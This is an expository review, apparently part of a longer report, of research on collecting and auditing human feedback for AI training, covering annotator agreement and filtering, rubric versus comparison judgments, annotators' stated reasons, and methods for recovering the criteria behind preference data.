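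The CoVal page on Hugging Face warns that many core versions are plausible and that the method can produce criteria that "drift from the data". Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the models' quirks may affect which criteria are removed as ambiguous or conflicting. To limit this effect, they relied on human review and on publishing the full version. But the full version contains only the criteria that survived the first round of cleaning, so readers can't use it to check that round. If the classifier marked someone's criterion as unclear because it was clumsily worded, that criterion is missing from both versions.

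OpenAI compared two ways of turning participants' rankings and reasons into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between the participants and the Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the human-led version, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then classified the written reasons as supporting, contradicting or not addressing each change.

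In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated process missed. But OpenAI found that human reading does not scale well, and expects it to work worse as the number of participants grows. The automated process depends on a model's interpretation of the Spec, so a different model could produce different proposals.

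Neither process gave participants the final say. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI concedes that heavy automation could make the results less legitimate, because people find the automated parts harder to interpret. It did not show participants the final proposals, and says it would have to go back and ask them to find out whether it had understood them.

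A developer could easily check a single comment by showing R-117 the three extracted principles before saving them, so that R-117 could correct a wrong verdict or add a missing point. None of the three projects had annotators confirm the converted records this way, so the best available estimate of fidelity still comes from three volunteers who judged 126 extracts from other people's comments.

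## Which form gives more reliable and more accurate judgments

Few studies have asked the same people to judge the same kind of work using two forms of feedback. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did so with practicing lawyers, who judged some legal answers against a rubric and others by pairwise comparison.

### Fifty-one lawyers and two forms

To test which form is more accurate, researchers need to know which answer is better without relying on either form. Yang and colleagues therefore created the differences in quality themselves. They took 30 tasks, such as analyzing a court's order on a motion to dismiss, from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task under instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. It wrote 50 versions at each level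 so the results would not depend on one unusually good answer.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and alternated between the two forms from task to task. For a rubric task, a lawyer scored one answer from each level against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. For a comparison task, the lawyer picked the better answer in each of the three possible pairs.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
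|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments favoring the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task and asks whether they put the three levels in the right order. With three levels it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{4}$$

where $d$ is the gap between a level's intended rank and the rank the lawyers gave it. The right order scores 1, swapping two neighboring levels gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. Random orders would average zero, so the rubrics did little better than chance.

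The gap between the forms is much smaller for single judgments than for pooled ones, because pooling makes comparisons much more accurate. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each had an independent 66.9% chance of picking the higher level, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling can't correct a rubric whose average scores don't rise with quality. The pooled rubric scores put the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on only 17 of the 30 tasks.

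The rubrics failed mainly because their criteria rarely distinguished between levels of quality. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate answers criterion by criterion, the two earned the same points 75% of the time. Most of the criteria were still relevant, since 80% of a sample of 84 corresponded to one of the six qualities, usually completeness. The result applies only to the rubrics the lawyers used, and better ones might well have done better.

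Eight language models acting as judges also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, favored the higher level 89.0% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics.

The lawyers' comparisons were more accurate than their rubric scores, but not very consistent. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time. Two lawyers taken at random favored the same level only 55.3% of the time, when chance would give 50%. That is close to the 55.7% expected if each lawyer independently picked the better answer 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, which may have lowered their agreement. The reported agreement coefficient for rubric scores was 0.442, based on 206 overlapping assessments. There were only three overlaps for comparisons, so the study can't show which form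 produces more agreement on the same answers.

### How much of the advantage was length

The better answers were also longer, so a lawyer who always picked the longer one would have chosen the higher-level answer in 99.3% of comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and repeated 300 comparisons involving an excellent answer. They left the excellent answer unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

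The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remaining part, $Q$:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives 0.133 for $L$ and 0.070 for $Q$, so about 66% of the advantage above chance was associated with length. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 44% to 94%. Under the model, lawyers would pick the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were the same length.

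This calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed only the length of the answers. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer legal answer may deserve to win because it covers more exceptions, and that the rewritten answers may have gained some useful analysis. The follow-up covered only comparisons, so nobody knows how the rubric scores would have changed or whether comparisons would still have come out ahead.

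The results by seniority are also hard to explain by expertise alone. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the higher level in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with 20 years or more, of whom there were only seven, did so in 55.7%. The most senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or they may have thought the "excellent" answers were not much better.

*JudgmentBench* is still the best direct evidence that experts can rank answers more accurately by comparing them than by filling in a rubric. It provides no evidence about written comments, because the lawyers did not give any, and the researchers did not train a model on either kind of judgment. A form of feedback that ranks answers well might still be bad for training a model, particularly if much of what it captures is the length of the answers.

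### How an agreement figure is made

Most datasets of human feedback have no intended order to check judgments against, so their creators report agreement between annotators instead. The level of agreement they report depends heavily on which judgments they count.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, give unusually full details of how they arrived at theirs. At least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4. The researchers used a weighted form of kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

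$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is how often one annotator gives a score of $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is how often that pair would occur by chance. A disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4. For helpfulness, kappa rose in two steps.

| Stage | Kappa | What the researchers and their supplier changed |
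|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | |
| After improvements | 0.706 | Clarified the guidelines, reviewed every annotation at least twice, kept only the three annotations that agreed most, and removed those from annotators they distrusted or who often disagreed with others |
| After post-processing | 0.791 | Removed answers whose remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the samples |

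In all, they excluded about half of the annotations. The clearer guidelines may have improved people's judgment, for example by settling how to score helpfulness when the user's request was unclear. But the same step removed dissenting scores, so the increase from 0.465 to 0.706 doesn't measure how much the guidelines helped. The increase to 0.791 came entirely from leaving out answers on which people still disagreed.

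Discarding answers on which annotators disagree raises kappa even when the scores are random. If two annotators score answers from 0 to 4 at random, kappa is about zero. A researcher who then discards every answer on which they differ by more than 2 points removes 24% of the answers. Among the rest, the average squared difference is 1.68, compared with 3.37 for chance pairings of the remaining scores. Kappa is now 1 − 1.68/3.37, or 0.5, which is higher than HelpSteer2's initial figure.

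Keeping the annotations that agree most can have an even stronger effect. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three must give the same answer. A researcher who keeps three matching answers to each question will report a perfect kappa of 1. The effect in HelpSteer2 was certainly smaller, because it used a five-point scale and added two extra annotators only when the first three disagreed badly.

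*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairwise comparisons. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most, then dropped pairs on which even those three differed by more than 2 points. They also removed any pair for which at least one annotator had called both answers invalid. The kappa therefore measures agreement only among the judgments that remained. The researchers credit the result to careful recruitment and quality control as well as to the filtering.

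There is a reasonable case for filtering training data, because some annotators who disagree with the rest have not read the answers properly, and their scores don't help train a reward model. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per answer, scored 66.1%. The answers in HelpSteer2 were also better, so filtering doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if filtering improves the training data, it doesn't make the resulting kappa a fair measure of how much the annotators agreed.

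Researchers in other fields have run into the same problem. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier project whose kappas rose from a range of 0.10 to 0.51 to a range of 0.35 to 0.67 after the researchers kept only sentences with majority agreement and settled some disputes by discussion. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), filtering also raised agreement, but the researchers did not present the higher figures as corrected values because they couldn't separate the effect of selecting items from one annotator's habit of leaving items blank. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested ways of removing suspected spammers, including one based on low kappa, and concluded that such filtering distorts the distribution of labels.

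The simplest remedy is to publish kappa before and after each step, along with how much data the step removed. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, also recommends reporting confidence intervals and accounting for missing annotations. Without this information, readers learn more from 0.890 and 0.465 about the two filtering policies than about the two groups of annotators. Comparisons between forms need the same caution, since the 83% to 92% agreement that Wu and colleagues found for marked errors came from a different task and measure.

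### When annotators have good reason to disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the judgments that such filters remove. Zhang and colleagues, three of whom helped create HelpSteer2, released the individual annotations for that dataset and for MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair. With no judgments removed, weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. The 0.389 is not directly comparable with the 0.791 for helpfulness, because Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the difference between the scores for two answers, which combines the errors in both.

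The researchers defined a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref diverged. They then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes, often finding more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
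| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether safety required a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than careless work. When a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one annotator may prefer a 53-word answer and another a 356-word answer, and neither is wrong. But some disagreement may come from mistakes. In up to a quarter of the cases (last row), an answer contained an error that some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. In those cases, a filter could remove the mistaken judgments, but it could also remove the only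 correct one, as could HelpSteer3's rule for choosing comments.

Ordinary reward models don't capture this kind of division. Zhang and colleagues trained some on majority labels and others on every individual vote, and both kinds predicted nearly as large a gap in score between two answers when people disagreed as when they agreed. LLM judges also consistently picked a winner when people were divided, so they gave lower ratings to chatbots that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

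As an alternative, the team trained reward models to predict the range of scores that different people might give each answer. These models were better at telling pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this line of work with models that predict both an average score and a spread. It trains them on the share of annotators who preferred each answer in datasets that include MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

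*Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats the method of combining annotators' votes as a decision about which interpretations the model learns from, and cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

Disagreement among annotators doesn't show whether they hold different views or are answering at random. Asking the same people again can help distinguish the two. Ghafouri and colleagues propose dividing the variation in scores into two parts, one from annotators who contradict themselves when the day, wording or order changes, and one from annotators who are consistent but differ from each other. A developer could then give less weight to the inconsistent annotators without excluding the consistent ones.

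*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people judge a chatbot's use of what it remembers about them. Ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on answers they had first called only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that some apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individuals without a settled preference.

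### Measuring agreement between comments

Kappa can't be calculated from written comments because they have no shared categories. If one annotator writes that ten days is too long to keep cooked rice and another writes that the answer should mention a sealed container more prominently, they have neither agreed nor disagreed, and each may accept the other's point.

Researchers usually measure agreement on free-form comments by having coders sort them into categories and calculating kappa for the coders. This shows whether two coders understood a comment in the same way, not whether two annotators had the same opinion of the answer. The kappa of 0.447 in *RLBFF*, for example, measured whether volunteers agreed about a model's interpretation of other people's comments.

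*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compared annotators' reasons for their labels in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labeled each item and explained their choices. Explanations tended to be more alike in meaning when the labels agreed, but only moderately. The researchers tentatively suggest that sorting explanations by type of reasoning reflects their similarity better than the labels do.

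*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares the labels and reasons annotators gave when they judged the same statement against a text and against a picture. The label and the reason could each change or stay the same, which gives four possible combinations. In one example, the annotator changed the label from "neutral" to "contradiction" but gave the same reason both times, that nothing established the scene was in Colorado. The annotator saw the evidence the same way but had changed their idea of what "contradiction" covers.

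The opposite case, in which annotators give the same label for different reasons, probably matters more for training. Two annotators may both prefer the three-day rice answer, one because it is safer and the other because it is shorter. Kappa counts this as full agreement. A developer who reads their comments would see that they may disagree about a pair in which the safer answer is longer.

A third approach is to rate how good the comments are. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) tested this in a programming course in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*. Nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model wrote 360 comments on 90 student answers. Three researchers scored each comment from 0 to 2 on five criteria: acknowledging what was right, identifying a flaw, guiding improvement, not giving away the answer, and sounding conversational.

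Weighted kappa between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.55 to 0.58 for the total score, after three rounds of practice and discussion. Agreement was highest (0.67 to 0.75) on whether a comment gave away the answer, which a reader can check fairly directly. It was among the lowest (0.44 to 0.46) on whether the comment identified an important flaw, the criterion closest to what an AI developer would want to know.

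The quality of the comments depended heavily on who wrote them. The assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63 out of 10, and semesters of experience made no visible difference. The model averaged 8.50 and was more consistent, with 79% of its comments scoring 8 or more, compared with 62% of the assistants'. When Chen and colleagues had the model score the comments, it rated its own higher than the researchers had and the assistants' lower. A developer who uses a language model to grade comments may therefore favor those written by another language model.

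This was a classroom study in which teaching assistants lost points for revealing the solution. That criterion would have to be reversed for AI training, where an annotator commenting on the rice answer should give the correct limit.

The studies described here measured how similar, clear or useful comments were, but not whether they were true. Comments are easier to check than scores, because someone can look up whether ten days is too long but not whether an answer deserves 2 out of 5. A study could have experts check the factual claims in a sample of comments and report the share that are correct.

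### Comments that a language model wrote

All these measures assume that the annotator wrote the comment. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen some that they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that less experienced researchers are missing cases.

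The 44% is a share of researchers, not of comments. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. These figures come from general crowdwork and may not hold for the screened annotators that AI companies hire.

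Researchers mostly guess at which answers are AI-generated. Those who had noticed the problem relied chiefly on a machine-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of them. Only five people had used detection software, which is unreliable when someone paraphrases the text. After finding suspect answers, 57% excluded at least some of them, while 14% kept some with no special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

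Machine-written comments could make a dataset look more reliable than it is. Text from language models tends to be fluent and similar from one writer to the next, and 24 of the 127 researchers who described the effects mentioned this similarity. If three annotators paste the rice answer into the same chatbot, they may return three comments that make the same point. A filter that keeps only the points all annotators make would then keep the chatbot's point and drop anything that only one person noticed. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines banned annotators from using language models, but the ban alone doesn't show how many complied.

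An annotator filling in a structured form can still ask a chatbot which answer is better and click on its choice, leaving no suspicious prose behind. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which those who saw a model's suggested labels often accepted them, which moved the overall results towards the model's. They felt more confident but worked no faster. When the researchers used these labels to test a model, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was as much as 0.56 higher on some categories than when they used labels from unassisted people.

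### What agreement is worth

The value of a high kappa depends partly on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators fill. If they stand in for the designers, the best check is to compare their judgments with the designers' own labels on a sample. Agreement among the annotators is a weaker check, since they may all have misread the instructions in the same way.

When annotators judge a question of fact, their agreement is useful as long as they are independent and more often right than wrong. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If a common myth about leftovers means that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and adding more annotators lowers its accuracy further.

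Coyne's objection to using agreement as a test applies both when annotators report a community's preferences and when they decide on the public's behalf. If a community is split 60 to 40 on whether a joke is offensive, the developer should record the percentage. When annotators decide for the public, a majority vote may be a fair way to settle the matter, but the argument for it is about fairness, not accuracy. In both cases the developer should check whether the annotators are representative, which kappa can't show.

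A single feedback record may involve all three roles. Whether ten days is safe is a question of fact, and whether the answer follows the company's preferred style is for the designers to judge. Whether a chatbot should volunteer safety warnings to adults who didn't ask for them is arguably for the public. Coyne therefore recommends separating these dimensions and checking each in its own way. Developers can't do this with a single preference between two answers, but they can at least attempt it with separate ratings or comments.

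After filtering, HelpSteer2 reports inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.793 for correctness but 0.548 for verbosity. Low agreement on correctness would be a warning sign, but some of the disagreement on verbosity probably comes from people wanting different amounts of detail. A developer who used training to remove that disagreement would lose information about users.

### An experiment that could settle the question

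The missing study would randomly assign annotators to four forms: comparisons, rubrics, free comments, and comments that a model converts into structured records for the annotator to confirm. All annotators would have the same total time and judge the same answers, so that agreement could be measured on identical material. They would work on supervised computers without chatbot access.

The researchers would plant faults in some of the answers and have independent experts verify the faults. Half of the faulty answers would be longer than the sound ones and half shorter, which would remove the problem with length that complicates *JudgmentBench*. The rubric writers would know in advance about only some types of fault. A further set of answer pairs would differ only in tone or format, with no correct choice between them.

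For each form, the researchers would report how many faults annotators found, how many they reported that didn't exist, and how often they preferred the sound answer. Coders who didn't know where the faults were would extract the claims from the comments. Some annotators would judge the same answers again after a month, to separate stable differences of opinion from noise. The researchers would publish agreement figures before removing anyone's judgments.

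An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 67% and 57% accuracy would require about 370 independent judgments per form. In practice it would take more, because judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other.

The second half of the study would train the same model separately on each form of feedback, repeating each run several times. Experts who had not served as annotators would then judge the models' answers without knowing which feedback each model was trained on. If comparisons gave the most accurate judgments but produced a model that padded its answers, developers would have reason to use comparisons for ranking and another form for training. If commenters found faults that the rubric did not cover, and the model trained on their comments made fewer such mistakes, low agreement between the comments would be a poor reason to reject them.

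## What an auditor can learn from the feedback that trained a model

Suppose a chatbot's advice to keep cooked rice for ten days has made people ill, and an auditor has to find out whether the training feedback encouraged it. The annotators have probably left, so the auditor has only the records the developer kept.

The table shows how far an auditor can answer their main questions from each of four kinds of record. A bare comparison contains only a prompt, two answers and a choice. The linked comment has all the fields of R-117's full record.

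| Question | Bare comparison | Rubric score, kept with its rubric | Unlinked comment | Linked comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged? | No answer | No answer | Only if the writer signed it | The annotator's code |
| Which instructions did they follow? | No answer | The criteria and weights | No answer | The instruction version |
| What did the judgment reward? | The winning answer, without a reason | The listed qualities | A stated reason, for an unknown answer | A stated reason, for a known answer |
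| What did the developer discard? | No answer | No answer | No answer | Whether a run left this record out |
| Did the record reach the model? | No answer | No answer | No answer | The training runs that used it |

Most of these differences come from the details linked to each record. If a comparison were stored with the same details as a linked comment, an auditor could learn as much from it as from the comment, except about what the judgment rewarded. Linked records don't show whether the developer deleted others, so the auditor also needs a log of deletions, or at least a count of the records at each stage.

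### Recovering the criteria behind the choices

Comparisons don't state their criteria, but an auditor with thousands of them can look for patterns. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, automated this search. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, or constitution. The inverse method starts from people's choices and looks for a short constitution that lets a language model reproduce them:

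$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{with } |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ is the set of original choices, $p_M(c)$ is the set of choices language model $M$ makes when following constitution $c$, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles.

A language model proposes principles that might explain the choice in each comparison, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, each time picking an answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The program drops principles that don't help predict the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct picks minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

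The 10% rule could remove the principle that the rice auditor is looking for. Suppose that among 100 comparisons of cooking advice, "select the shorter answer" applies to 90 and predicts 50 correctly and 40 incorrectly, for a net score of 10. "Select the answer with a safe storage time" applies to only 8 and predicts all of them correctly, for a net score of 8. The program would keep the first principle and drop the second. An auditor interested in rare faults would have to lower the threshold.

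Findeis and colleagues tested the method on human choices from AlpacaEval, a dataset for comparing chatbots. In one test they reversed every choice, so that a model relying on its default judgments would usually be wrong. They extracted a constitution from 65 reversed comparisons and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without the constitution and 66% with it. With 324 comparisons in each half, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles evidently contained information about the choices. When the researchers left the choices as they were, the constitution did not improve on GPT-4o's default judgments. A good prediction score is then weak evidence for the principles, because the model would have made much the same choices without them.

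They also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 comparisons. In data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, a principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57.1% of the choices to which it applied. In AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists matched 73.4% of the choices to which it applied, but it applied to only 12.2% of the comparisons there.

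This method can test only principles that a language model has already proposed. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead finds consistent differences between the answers first and then describes them in words. A program subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's, and a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, re-expresses the difference using a few features from a fixed set. The researchers used 32 features per dataset, with an average of four active per pair of answers.

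GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with the network's own values. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

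Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $z_j$ is how much more strongly A shows feature $j$ than B does, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If $\beta_j$ is 0.4 and the answers are otherwise evenly matched, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. Including length keeps $\beta_j$ from being large merely because feature $j$ tends to appear in longer answers.

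Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. On average, they recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third includes anything the reward model learned that the features couldn't express.

In data from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was later called, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, after controlling for length. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the refusals were often correct and that users had voted for toxic alternatives. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that showed this pattern most strongly and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. A model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. The new model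 scored 46.2%, and its other abilities did not get measurably worse. The feature had therefore identified records that affected training, which a correlation between features and votes could not show.

In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed the votes against refusals.

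Their method can also show what a model could never have learned from a dataset. It looks for differences between answers without using the annotators' choices, so an auditor could run this check before reading any judgments. If every rice answer in the data recommends ten days, no annotator can favor one that recommends three. The researchers found a real example in two datasets whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in style and in whether the chatbot engaged with a contentious subject at all. In Community Alignment, they differed in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment.

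Community Alignment also stores a code for each annotator, so the researchers could estimate how much individuals differed. Most annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Without the codes, an auditor would see only the average preference.

### What the recovered criteria leave open

Both groups of researchers warn that their methods find correlations and can't show why anyone chose an answer. Several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. If the safe rice answer is also the shorter one in every pair, the auditor would need annotators' comments, or new pairs in which the safe answer is longer, to tell whether annotators preferred safety or brevity.

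Movva and colleagues add that a model can learn a feature from people's choices even if the feature didn't cause them. A correlation may therefore be enough for an auditor who wants to know what the model learned from the data, but not for one who wants to know whether the annotators understood their instructions.

A short description of a feature can also mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that this was because the users' questions had nothing to do with sustainability. Hostility to environmental concerns seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning. The researchers recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading the records behind them. They also warn that a reward model might learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where they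 are relevant.

The method is weakest at detecting factual errors like the one in the rice case. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The answers "ten days" and "three days" probably have very similar embeddings. Inverse Constitutional AI might do better here if its language model has learned how long rice keeps, but then the criterion comes partly from that model's training.

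Other researchers examine the reward model instead of the dataset. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents a reward model whose features GPT-4o can describe by reading the texts that activate them. One feature responds to calculation and programming, another to themes such as privacy and respect. An auditor who analyzed both the dataset and the reward model could compare what the annotators seemed to favor with what the model learned from them.

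### Does a written reason explain the choice?

An annotator's comment may not give the real reasons for a choice, which these methods have to infer. Psychologists have known for decades that people can be wrong about their own reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings.

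Petter Johansson and colleagues later tested whether people would defend a choice they had never made. In 2005, they asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

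Wu tried the same trick on preference annotation. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After some of the choices, they saw one answer under a heading saying they had selected it, and explained why it was better. In four of each person's 20 trials, this was the answer they had rejected. The page didn't label the answer A or B, and the other answer was no longer visible.

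Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Explanations written after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so an auditor couldn't identify them by length or writing time.

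The 9% of swaps counted as noticed probably understates how often people noticed them. Wu counted a swap only if the written explanation explicitly objected to it, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that an annotator who notices a swap but says nothing leaves the same record as one who noticed nothing. That is true of the label, but the difference matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the comment was sincere. Some participants also wrote reasons that fitted their original choice instead of the answer on the screen, so their comments still contained information about that choice.

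The two answers in many of the pairs may also have been close in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People might notice a swap more often if one answer contained a dangerous error, which the experiment didn't test. The study is also small and has a single author. Because 11 of the 50 participants made all 18 detections, the true detection rate is less certain than 200 trials would suggest.

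The experiment shows that a specific, fluent reason doesn't prove the annotator had that reason when choosing. It doesn't show that reasons given for unswapped choices are usually false. One of Wu's suggested remedies is to ask annotators to state their criteria before they choose.

For many audits, though, the annotator's real motive matters less than whether the comment is accurate. R-117 may have preferred the three-day answer because it was shorter, and may have thought of food safety only when asked for a reason. Ten days is still too long to keep cooked rice, and the auditor can check that claim against the answer and against food-safety guidance. If the comment is linked and dated, it also shows that the developer had a warning about this advice in March. This use of comments works best for claims about facts or about what an answer contains or omits, because a comment such as "This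 one sounds more natural" is much harder to check.

Movva and colleagues tested whether annotators' reasons correspond to real differences between the answers. They took 5,000 comparisons with written explanations and had a language model check whether each explanation matched the features active in that pair. The sparse autoencoder had found these features without seeing the explanations. For 60.4% of the explanations, at least one of the four active features matched, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The reasons therefore tend to describe real differences. But the match doesn't show that the reason caused the choice, because someone inventing a reason afterwards would also mention a real difference, as Wu's participant did with the planet.

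An experiment could test that more directly. The developer could change only "ten days" to "three days" in the rejected rice answer and show the new pair to other annotators. If they still preferred the shorter answer about as often, the time limit probably had little to do with the original preference. An auditor could request this test for a few important records, but doing so for thousands would be impractical.

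### Following a record through processing

Training programs use the choice but usually not the comment, so the auditor also has to find out how the choice was used. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a study of the public documents on six model families.

The first filter might remove R-117's comparison. Anthropic's early work, published in 2022, excluded ties and comparisons in which the annotator chose only the weakest available preference. For Llama 3, Meta removed pairs whose answers were too similar. Such a rule could easily exclude two rice answers that differ only in the number of days, even though that pair would isolate the fault better than any other.

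Even if the comparisons were kept, an auditor may need details stored elsewhere to interpret them. When Anthropic collected data on harmlessness, it asked annotators to provoke the chatbot into bad behavior and then choose the *more* harmful answer. An auditor who had the choices but not the instructions could assume that the annotators had chosen the less harmful answers.

Developers then decide how much each record counts. Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adjusted the balance between them afterwards. Meta experimented with different proportions of helpfulness examples, borderline cases and attempts to provoke the model. For Llama 2, it also used the strength of each preference, by adding a margin $m$ to the reward model's loss:

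$$L=-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)$$

Suppose the reward model already scores the three-day answer one point higher. With no margin, the loss is 0.31. If R-117 rated the answer significantly better and the developer gave that rating a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes the scores further apart. The effect of R-117's choice therefore also depends on the strength rating in the record and the margin the developer picked.

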